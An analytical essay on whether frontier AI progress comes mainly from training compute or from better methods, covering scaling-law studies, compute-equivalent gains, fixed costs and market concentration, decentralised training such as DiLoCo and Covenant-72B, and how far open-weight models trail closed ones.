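Here y is the model's score as a fraction and C is its training compute. The period term is the same for all models released at about the same time, so it measures progress shared across the field. The developer term measures how much better a company's models consistently do than their compute and release date would predict, which is the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

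The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to it, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. A model that scores 50% has even odds, so ten times the compute would raise its odds to 2.2 to 1 and its score to about 69%. A model that scores 90% would rise only to 95%.

Compute and methods enter the same sum, so the formula can convert an improvement in methods into an equivalent increase in compute. The period term rose by 0.69 between early 2023 and late 2024. To match a model from late 2024 using the methods of early 2023, a developer would have needed 0.69 / 0.79 = 0.88 powers of ten more compute, or about 7.5 times as much. By the same conversion, Nvidia and Microsoft used compute about 61 times as efficiently as small developers, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. Among models from the same company, after allowing for compute and date, one at the 90th percentile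 was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

Compute mattered most at the frontier. Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, scored 30%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last, scored 85%. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. They conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead without better access to compute, and that private methods are mainly useful for making smaller, cheaper models.

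### Doubts about the compute figures

OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute. The study uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, forty times the top of Barnett's range for frontier models in 2025. The formula predicts a better model than GPT-4.5 from that much compute, and the remainder term absorbs the shortfall, which makes GPT-4.5 look unusually inefficient for an OpenAI model. At 10²⁶ FLOP it would not look unusual, which suggests that the estimate is too high.

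Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the outside estimates, which made DeepSeek-V3 the best model, at 73%. They put its training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token applied to all 671 billion parameters. But V3 uses only 37 billion of them on each token, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an eighteenth of their figure and only four times as much as Llama 2 70B.

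The table shows how much these corrections matter if the coefficient stays at 0.79.

| Best model | Training compute (FLOP) | Gain over Llama 2 70B, in log-odds | Part due to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, as published | 4 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 | 2.9 (more than all of it) |
| GPT-4.5, at the top of Barnett's range | 10²⁶ | 2.5 | 1.6 (65%) |
| DeepSeek-V3, as published | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 | 1.5 (81%) |
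| DeepSeek-V3, counting active parameters | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 | 0.5 (25%) |

The published table gives DeepSeek-V3's total gain as 2.5, but the scores imply 1.8. Correcting the compute of every model of this type would also change the coefficient, so the last row is only a rough guide. Still, four times the compute should have raised Llama 2's score from 30% to about 41%, and V3 scored 73%, so most of the improvement must have come from better methods and data.

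The percentages for the frontier also depend on the baseline level of compute. The published coefficients reproduce the 77% and 88% only if the baseline is near 10¹⁸ FLOP, about enough to train a tiny model. With a baseline of 10²² FLOP, compute would explain 52% of Llama 2's performance and 81% of GPT-4.5's.

The 61-fold difference between developers has little to do with the leaders. The formula puts OpenAI at about 10 times the efficiency of a small developer and Anthropic at about 9 times, but the data include few of their models. The 95% range for OpenAI is roughly 0.2 to 550 times, so the study can't establish that OpenAI's methods are better than a small developer's.

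Some of Nvidia's apparent efficiency comes from compute used to train an earlier, larger model. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, and the most efficient model to reach that score was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at 10^21.4 FLOP. Nvidia made it by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and then distilling the original into the smaller model. The 10^21.4 FLOP is about what the distillation took and excludes the larger model's pretraining, which took several hundred times as much compute.

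Other results in the paper also weaken the case for compute. Among the larger models from major developers, ten times the compute added only 0.47 to the log-odds, enough to raise 50% to about 61%. The researchers left out ten reasoning models because their data didn't include the compute these models use while answering. Adding them back made frontier progress depend less on compute, though compute remained the largest factor. It was also the largest factor on a mathematics test, where its share at the frontier fell from 75% to 73%. The data end in March 2025, before most of the growth in reinforcement learning.

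More compute is clearly associated with better scores, and the leaders have far more of it than anyone else, but the 88% figure is much less certain.

### Ideas that work better with more compute

The formula treats a better method as a fixed multiplier, worth 7.5 times the compute to both a start-up and Google. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small models with and without the main improvements of recent years. A method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match an older method. The paper lets this gain vary with scale. If the old method reaches a certain error with C FLOP, the new one reaches it with C / f(C) FLOP, where f(C) is the gain and may be larger for a big run than for a small one.

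The team began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time, such as the method of marking word order or the algorithm for adjusting the weights. Most of these changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching from LSTMs to Transformers, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. When the team scaled up Transformers with and without the improvements made since 2017, the newer version's advantage stayed roughly constant.

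By contrast, switching from LSTMs to Transformers saved more compute at lower error. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an error of 3.4 above the scaling law's floor, and 29 times less to reach 2.5.

The scaling formula explains why. For each design, the error above the floor is k·C^(−α), and the Transformer has the larger α. Gundlach and colleagues measured the Transformer's α as 0.093, so cutting its error from 3.4 to 2.5 takes about 27 times the compute. The same cut takes about 100 times the compute for the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows by a factor of 100 / 27, or 3.7, from 7.9 to 29.

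A shared idea can therefore help compute-rich laboratories most. Suppose one laboratory has ten times the compute of another. Its error above the floor is about 15% lower than the other's if both use LSTMs, and 19% lower if both switch to Transformers. Both laboratories improve, but the gap between them widens, even though both can use the design for free.

Gundlach and colleagues found one other improvement of this kind. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published scaling laws and recommended spending most additional compute on larger models and relatively little on more text. DeepMind corrected this with its own scaling laws in 2022. The two recipes are nearly the same for small training runs but differ more as runs get larger, so the correction helped developers with the largest budgets most.

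### How far the extrapolation carries

Gundlach and colleagues tested models with only 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They extrapolated the results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. They estimate that at that scale, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers would have the same effect as multiplying compute by 352. The largest test runs probably used around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers a factor of about 100,000.

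Small errors in α make a large difference over such a long extrapolation. The study's figures imply that the Transformer's advantage grows about 2.2-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, or roughly 54-fold over the full range. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller, the growth would be about 20-fold, and if it were 25% larger, about 145-fold. An LSTM expert might also have found better settings, since few people have tried to scale LSTMs up. Earlier studies of other designs found little change in the exponent.

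The extrapolation has some support. At 2017 compute levels, it implies that the Transformer is 77 times as efficient, close to the factor of 60 that Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated from published models in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). This makes the direction of the effect fairly reliable, but not the figure of 352.

The finding applies to two ideas that every serious developer adopted years ago. It doesn't show that the next improvement will favour large laboratories, since the smaller changes after 2017 didn't appear to. A new design as important as the Transformer might favour them.

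Scale also complicates any estimate of how fast methods improve:

| Estimate | Period | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 22,000× | 2.8× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 2023 compute levels | 2012–2023 | 3,360× | 2.1× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10¹⁶ FLOP | 2012–2023 | 20× | 1.3× |
| Mertens and colleagues, all models | early 2023 to late 2024 | 7.5× | about 3.5× |
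| Mertens and colleagues, major developers only | early 2023 to late 2024 | 2.2× | about 1.6× |

Someone who trains only small models has thus seen slow progress, slower than the improvement in chips. The last estimate is statistically indistinguishable from no progress. The last two rows may differ because small developers were catching up on methods that major developers already used.

The comparison also depends on the starting point. The efficiency of successive Transformers keeps rising by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, simply because developers train them with more compute, but it doesn't rise at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. If a forecast says methods will keep getting two or three times better every year, a good deal of that improvement may therefore come from growth in compute.

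### What it costs to find an idea

If new ideas came only from enormous experiments, the leaders' compute would give them an advantage in ideas too. Barnett tested whether ideas require such experiments by examining 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated how much compute was used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

Many of the 36 innovations took little compute to develop. FlashAttention took about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 could do in less than three weeks. Nine took almost none because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so their inventors only had to check that the program ran properly. Some of these still required many chips at once. ZeRO, a method of dividing a model's training data and settings among chips, briefly needed hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

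Barnett then asked how many improvements researchers could have developed under strict limits on compute. A cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, which was a hundredth of GPT-3's, would have allowed about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100s. These estimates probably overstate the effect of such limits, because researchers with fewer chips could have planned their experiments more carefully or run them for longer.

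Finding ideas is taking more compute, though. Among improvements that used a significant amount of compute, the amount grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 3.4. If that continued, the typical improvement in 2028 would need about 10²⁴ FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, the experiments would cost about $1.4 million, which is a lot for a university group but very little for OpenAI.

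The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives more evidence that good ideas can be cheap. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on one machine with eight H100s. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times as fast in about two years. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each 1% of speed-up took about 16 hours of work, worth around $2,500, and that most of that time went on ideas that failed.

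Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments. If a laboratory tries ten ideas at equal cost and publishes only the one that works, the published figure covers a tenth of what it spent. Researchers usually stop a bad experiment early, so the true total is probably less than ten times the published figure. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent ten times as much on research compute as on its final runs in 2024, which suggests that unreported spending is still large. Barnett also had to leave out the private methods of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which run the largest experiments.

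Large-scale tests may matter even more. A method that speeds up a small model might do nothing for a large one, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose value grows with compute can look unremarkable in a small experiment. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP might want to try a new method at a tenth of that scale first, which would cost about $70 million at the prices used earlier. So only a few companies can find out whether a method invented at a university is worth using in a frontier model.

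### The acceleration of 2026

The best recent evidence on methods comes from OpenAI's own records. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss, the L in the scaling formula, is a model's error in predicting text. OpenAI measured it on its own computer code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

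*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out one internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A standard scaling law would instead predict that the loss falls more and more slowly if compute grows steadily, because every tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining error.

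But the earlier pace was surprisingly slow. The scaling formula roughly shows how fast "effective compute" (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) had to grow to produce each trend. Nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's code, so the table uses two possible values. It assumes a starting loss of 0.9 and again sets α at 0.1 for illustration.

| Assumed floor | Growth in effective compute, before February 2026 | Growth since then |
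|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3× a year | 7× a year |
| 0.4 | 1.6× a year | 42× a year |

Compute for frontier training grew about fivefold a year, and better methods perhaps made that compute two or three times as effective each year, so effective compute should have grown 10- to 15-fold a year. The trend up to early 2026 is far below that with either floor. Whether the trend since then is above it depends entirely on which floor is used.

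A comment on the forum LessWrong gives a plausible explanation for the acceleration. According to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of unused compute available. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had similarly described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation.

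The measurements also have weaknesses. The commentator Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the test set is small and that GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, which would hide some of the progress made before 2026 and exaggerate the change of pace. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, tested on the same code with the same tokens, scored 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. So another company with a great deal of compute could achieve at least that part of OpenAI's progress.

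Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect some of the most valuable ideas. It barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though OpenAI's models improved enormously in that period through post-training and reasoning. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of ability began to rise faster when reasoning models appeared. The fourth, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no such acceleration. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to using ten times the pretraining compute, although such models cost more to run. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool but stressed that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

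### When models do the research

Pachocki expects that AI could do for pretraining what it has just done for mathematics. He thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances is conceivable as soon as 2027, and says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models.

Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff, and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times). METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI for research. It ruled out additional compute as the cause, and thought that a wave of hiring or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't have sustained it.

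METR had better access than any other outsider, but readers can't check its main conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public version. Anthropic also has three stronger internal models, which make it hard to believe that the company made a single jump and then continued at its old pace. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could still argue this if the public models were the only evidence.

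It isn't clear why Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2025. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's progress sped up about as much in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models and AI agents were still too weak to help much with research. Perhaps Anthropic was late to use reinforcement learning on a large scale. If so, much of its acceleration came from an idea that OpenAI had shown to work and DeepSeek had published.

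Direct tests of AI models as researchers are rare. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on an advanced entry in the NanoGPT speedrun. The Decoder reports that the best two, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, respectively. Human improvements cost $2,500 per 1%, so this was poor value for $10,000, though the models were cheaper than people for the first small gains. Both companies have since released much stronger models. METR (2026) also cites user reports that AI makes researchers about two or four times as productive, but advises great caution with such figures.

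If AI does take over much of the research, compute and ideas will be harder to separate, because AI researchers run on chips and so do the experiments they design. Romer's disk-drive maker relied on human engineers, and even a rich company can't easily hire ten times as many good ones, but it can run ten times as many copies of a model if it has the chips. A company could then, for the first time, buy ideas in roughly the way it buys training runs. Ten times the copies won't produce ten times the discoveries, though, because many will try the same things and all of them need chip time for experiments.

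Ideas developed by AI agents would also be easier to keep secret. An AI agent doesn't leave for a competitor or talk about its failed experiments at a conference, and the company owns the complete record of the agent's work. But the people who supervise the agents can still change jobs, and competitors can still learn what is possible from every new product. Competitors can also rent AI agents to do research, but only those based on models that the leaders have chosen to sell access to.

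## Why does training stay concentrated when the methods are known?

Anyone can read how DeepSeek trained its models, but only about four companies lead the field. This is mostly because of the cost of research and training, which a company pays whether it has a thousand users or a billion, and which rises as the leaders compete. Scarce chips make things harder for small companies. The need to gather chips and power in one place matters less, because the largest companies already train across several sites and groups of strangers have trained a mid-sized model over the internet.

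### Spreading the cost over more users

Suppose two companies each spend $2 billion training a model, and one has 100 million users while the other has 10 million. Training costs the larger company $20 per user and the smaller one $200. If answering each user's questions costs another $50 a year, the larger company must earn $70 per user to break even in the first year, and the smaller one $250.

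*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes both these economies of scale and economies of scope. The same model can edit text, check code and plan a holiday, so its owner can spread the cost over several markets as well as many users.

The $2 billion covers only the final run, though. OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost about ten times as much as its final runs, and at that ratio the company would spend $20 billion in all.

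| Users | Cost per user, final run only ($2 billion) | Cost per user, all research compute ($20 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $200 | $2,000 |
| 100 million | $20 | $200 |
| 1 billion | $2 | $20 |

Experiments are therefore a bigger barrier than the final training run, and secrecy raises their cost because each company has to repeat work that others have already done.

The advantage of size also shrinks as companies grow. In the right-hand column, growing from 10 million users to 100 million saves $1,800 per user, while growing from 100 million to a billion saves only $180. Fixed costs are therefore a strong reason to expect few frontier developers, but a weaker reason to expect just one.

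### Chips, power and investors

Most developers depend on the same few suppliers. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024, and several other steps in chipmaking have a near-monopolist. Memory is also scarce. Fast memory often accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025). *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) models a lasting shortage in which the cost of computing improves by only 10% a year, compared with 25% in its main scenario.

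High prices affect every buyer, but in a shortage the companies that can commit billions of dollars in advance are more likely to get chips at all. Ending Nvidia's dominance of the chip market would not change that. Google designs its own chips, and The Decoder reports in *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* that the Chinese delivery company Meituan trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese chips. Meituan still needed more than 50,000 of them. Scarcity adds to large companies' advantage, but they would have most of it without a shortage.

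Electricity is a smaller obstacle for anyone who can afford the chips. Kryś and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2025 at well above 100 megawatts, roughly the supply of 80,000 households, and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can deliver that much to one site, but developers can split training across several data centres, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and Google with Gemini 1.5.

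Investors have repeatedly funded newcomers. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, had one of the three models users rated highest 17 months after he founded it. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough can enter the market. Start-ups with less money have dropped out. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff as part of a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.AI. Adept and Character.AI both had co-founders who had helped write the Transformer paper, so these two companies hardly lacked knowledge. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing played an important part in all three deals.

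Researchers outside companies often depend on donations. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced the largest run so far by Marin, a project that publishes its code, experiments and training logs as it works. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori donated the compute through their foundation. The model has 535 billion parameters but uses 23 billion per token, and the plan was to train it on 18 trillion tokens. That takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $3.4 million of chip time at the chip speed and price used earlier. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need 200 times as much compute.

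Compute also attracts the people who know how to use it, because researchers prefer employers who can give them access to chips. The share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022. A newcomer therefore often has to pay a premium to hire researchers from the leading labs.

### Why a larger market may not have more leaders

If the cost of entry stayed the same, a growing market would have room for more developers. *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, by the economist John Sutton, explains why growing markets often don't add more firms. A sunk cost is money that a firm can't recover if it leaves the market. Some sunk costs, such as the cost of the smallest efficient factory, are exogenous, meaning that technology sets them. Others are endogenous, meaning that firms choose how much to spend, usually on research or advertising that makes customers willing to pay more.

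In a simple model with an exogenous cost, the number of firms is

N = √(S / F)

where S is customers' total spending in a year and F is the sunk cost per firm, also per year. If F is $2 billion and customers spend $50 billion, the market supports five firms. If spending rises to $200 billion, it supports ten.

Now let each firm choose F, and suppose that making its product 1% better raises F by γ%. The number of firms then follows from

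N + 1/N − 2 = γ/2

The formula no longer includes market size, so if γ is 6.4, each market has five firms. Each firm spends $2 billion in the smaller market and $8 billion in the larger one. A bigger market makes a better product more profitable, so every firm spends more to keep up, and the higher cost keeps other firms out.

Chilean shops fit this pattern. *Testing for Endogenous Sunk Costs in the Retail Industry* (Román, 2010) found that larger markets were less concentrated in the kinds of retail where endogenous costs were unlikely. Among supermarkets, which probably advertise more, concentration did not vary with market size.

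AI companies compete on quality, and the number of leaders has grown much less than the market. Korinek and Vipra described a single leader in September 2023 and listed four closely matched ones in November 2024: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Goldstein and Salib (2026) name the same four, with some doubt about xAI, in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay for the Minnesota Law Review. The whole generative AI market was worth an estimated $3 billion in 2023, and Anthropic alone took in nearly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Two years is a short period to judge from, but since late 2024 more customers have so far brought bigger budgets without adding leaders.

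Other features of AI fit Sutton's theory less well. In his basic model, a firm's spending improves only its own product, whereas AI companies learn from each other's papers, staff and models. Chips are also only partly a sunk cost, since a company can rent out those it no longer needs, as SpaceXAI does to Anthropic. Finally, the formula describes firms that cover their costs, but in 2025 OpenAI spent more on research and development than it earned in revenue. Investors are paying for a market they expect to exist later. If they stop investing, the number of leading companies could fall quickly.

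Nobody has measured γ for AI. If customers judged quality by prediction error alone, the scaling exponent of 0.1 used earlier would make γ about 10, which would leave room for roughly seven leaders. If a small drop in error lets a model finish jobs it used to fail, customers will pay much more for it, so γ is lower and fewer firms can survive. Differences in taste let more firms survive, because a customer who prefers Claude for programming may prefer ChatGPT for mathematics. Sutton's theory is therefore a good explanation of why the frontier stays small, but it can't predict whether three or eight companies will remain there.

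### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. In symbols, with C for cost and Q for the total quantity, divided in any way into Q₁ and Q₂:

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

By this definition, a model with a $2 billion fixed cost and a constant cost per user is always a natural monopoly, because two companies would spend the $2 billion twice. In the first version of *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Korinek and Vipra saw a "strong tendency" towards natural monopoly.

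They had softened this claim by November 2024. By then, 16 laboratories had overtaken the original GPT-4, and OpenAI had cut the cost of generating text by 92% in less than 20 months. In the later version, they write that rising costs reduce the number of developers a market of a given size can support, but that the market is also growing and nobody knows which will grow faster.

Goldstein and Salib argue that AI is not a natural monopoly, because duplicating a fixed cost does little harm if it is small compared with demand. They estimate that training GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion, while OpenAI spent around $5 billion on answering questions and expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. But the $1 billion leaves out most of the research. They attribute OpenAI's losses mainly to investment in research and growth, and a company must keep making that investment to stay at the frontier.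 If it is included, the fixed cost is larger than the revenue.

They also argue that matching the best model six months later is cheap. They cite an estimate that better methods halve the cost of training every eight months, but at that rate matching a $2 billion model would still cost about $1.2 billion after six months and $250 million after two years. Their other reason, diminishing returns to compute, is more persuasive. With an exponent of 0.1, a developer with a tenth of the compute gets an error whose distance from the floor is only 26% greater. So a company can build a slightly worse model cheaply, but matching the leader takes either much more money or a longer wait.

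The essay's main cost comparison has the same weakness. It compares DeepSeek-V3, at just over $5 million, with GPT-4, which cost more than $100 million but came out 21 months earlier. Goldstein and Salib accept that the $5 million excludes DeepSeek's research, but argue that anyone can now build a V3-level model for that price because the research is done. Meta's imperfect copy of GPT-3 suggests that a newcomer would have to spend considerably more.

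The two pairs of authors agree about much of the market. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in an April draft of *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected some market power among the leaders and intense competition behind them. Goldstein and Salib accept that roughly four firms dominate the frontier, and base most of their case on the many developers who follow. A hospital that wants a model to draft routine letters has dozens of suppliers, some of them free, while a software company that needs the best programming agent has about four. They disagree about whether the leaders' advantage lasts long enough to do harm. Goldstein and Salib think a few months of high profits are a useful reward for innovation, while Korinek and Vipra want competition authorities to watch mergers and exclusive deals closely.

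The cost gap between frontier models and "good enough" ones may be widening. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* projects that by 2030 a frontier run will cost $18 billion to $38 billion, while reaching a "good enough" level will cost about $5 million. The smaller figure is based on a developer starting from an open-weight model, whose pretraining somebody else has already paid for.

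User feedback could still concentrate the frontier in a single company. In the formal model of *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), this happens when customer data improves the leader's product fast enough to outweigh old data's loss of value. There is little sign of this in practice. Goldstein and Salib point out that models now improve mostly by practising in artificial environments that engineers build, and Korinek and Vipra agree that user data isn't the main source of better quality.

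Korinek and Vipra worry more about AI that does AI research, because the laboratory with the best internal model would improve its next one fastest. METR's findings at Anthropic make this more plausible than it was in 2024. If one company could improve its models this way faster than others could copy them, it could pull ahead of the other leaders, even if many cheap models remained on sale.

### Training across distant sites

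Pooling thousands of small groups of chips over the internet would be the most direct challenge to concentration. Kryś and colleagues distinguish *distributed* training, in which one organisation uses several distant sites, from *decentralised* training, in which many independent participants contribute chips.

Normally, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and all the groups exchange their updates after every step. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

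DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, avoids most of these exchanges. Google DeepMind researchers published it in 2023. Every site starts with the same weights, θ, and trains its own copy for up to 500 steps without contacting the others. Site r ends up with weights θ_r and sends only the total change, Δ_r = θ − θ_r. In simplified form, the new shared weights are

θ_new = θ − a · (average of Δ_r over all sites)

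where a sets how far the model moves. All sites then copy θ_new and begin the next round.

The copies drift apart between exchanges, which usually makes training less efficient. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. A very rough extrapolation of that trend suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

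Later methods also compress what the sites send. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. In each round, they trained for 20 minutes, then sent only the largest 1 in 64 of their changes to the model, rounded to 2 bits each, and saved the rest for later rounds. Each exchange took 70 seconds, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. Anyone with the hardware could join, and an automatic check tested whether each contribution reduced the model's error before accepting it.

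The resulting model performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2, but did worse on some tests of common sense. *ImportAI 449* judged that people would have been pleased with it in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

Lidin and colleagues call Covenant-72B the largest run of its kind. 0G Labs (2026) disputes this. It says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 and has begun retraining it in public so that others can check. The network behind Covenant-72B planned a trillion-parameter run, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). In late July, Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) still gave 72 billion parameters as the record.

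The decentralised training run for Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run. Its participants lost only about 5% of their time to slow connections, but they lacked chips. They had about 160 at once, while a frontier developer uses 100,000 or more. These figures don't support Fair Observer's further claim that decentralised training has overcome every major objection, including cost and scale.

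The computation used in decentralised training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. Epoch AI calculates that decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. It doubts that they will, because decentralised projects would need to find enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, had enough computing power at its peak for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Going beyond today's frontier would take an investment closer to the $30 billion that people have put into equipment for the Bitcoin network. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised projects are unlikely to catch up this decade, though they could produce large open models that trail the leaders.

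Reinforcement learning may help groups without a large computing cluster. Much of its compute goes to generating attempts at problems, and many computers can do this separately, each using a slightly outdated copy of the model. In one run, INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines generated attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model.

The largest companies can use all these methods too. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers how a developer might divide a 10-gigawatt run among several sites. Such a developer would have faster links and far more chips than any group of volunteers. Kryś and colleagues expect these companies to stay ahead for the same reason. Low-communication training lets a developer put chips wherever there is power, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips needed, and with many sites it requires more of them.

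## How far behind are the followers, and will they catch up?

In 2026 the best open-weight models were usually three to seven months behind the best closed ones. The gap depends on the tests, the date and the definition of catching up. Researchers compare open-weight with closed models because this roughly separates followers from leaders: the leaders are American companies that keep their weights private, and most of the strongest followers are Chinese companies that publish theirs. Epoch AI compared countries instead and found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

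### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months, or 8 points, behind the frontier since January (90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points). The average lag from 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

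Four months and 8 points don't seem to fit together. Epoch AI also calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, 8 points take

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

The explanation is that Epoch AI defined catching up leniently. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not *significantly* better. To test this, it recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark scores, and counted the open-weight model as level with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months, much closer to 6.9. On 28 May, for example, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 points, a score Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed 191 days earlier.

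The lenient test also makes the lag look shorter when scores are noisier, because noise makes it easier to win 5% of the recalculations. Six months is the better estimate of how much earlier a closed model first did as well.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on task length instead. METR estimates how long a task can be, in the time a skilled person would need, before a model fails half the time. Mozilla found that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight ones could. It also found that the length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, which gives the lag:

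log₂(1.74) × 5.5 ≈ 4.4 months

Mozilla estimates a doubling time of 3.9 months for open-weight models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. This is a weak basis for a forecast, because Mozilla campaigns for open software and calls its own calculation a simplified reproduction.

A similar forecast has already failed. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended a line through the shrinking lags on another index, and the line reached zero around that date. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the lag at 93 days.

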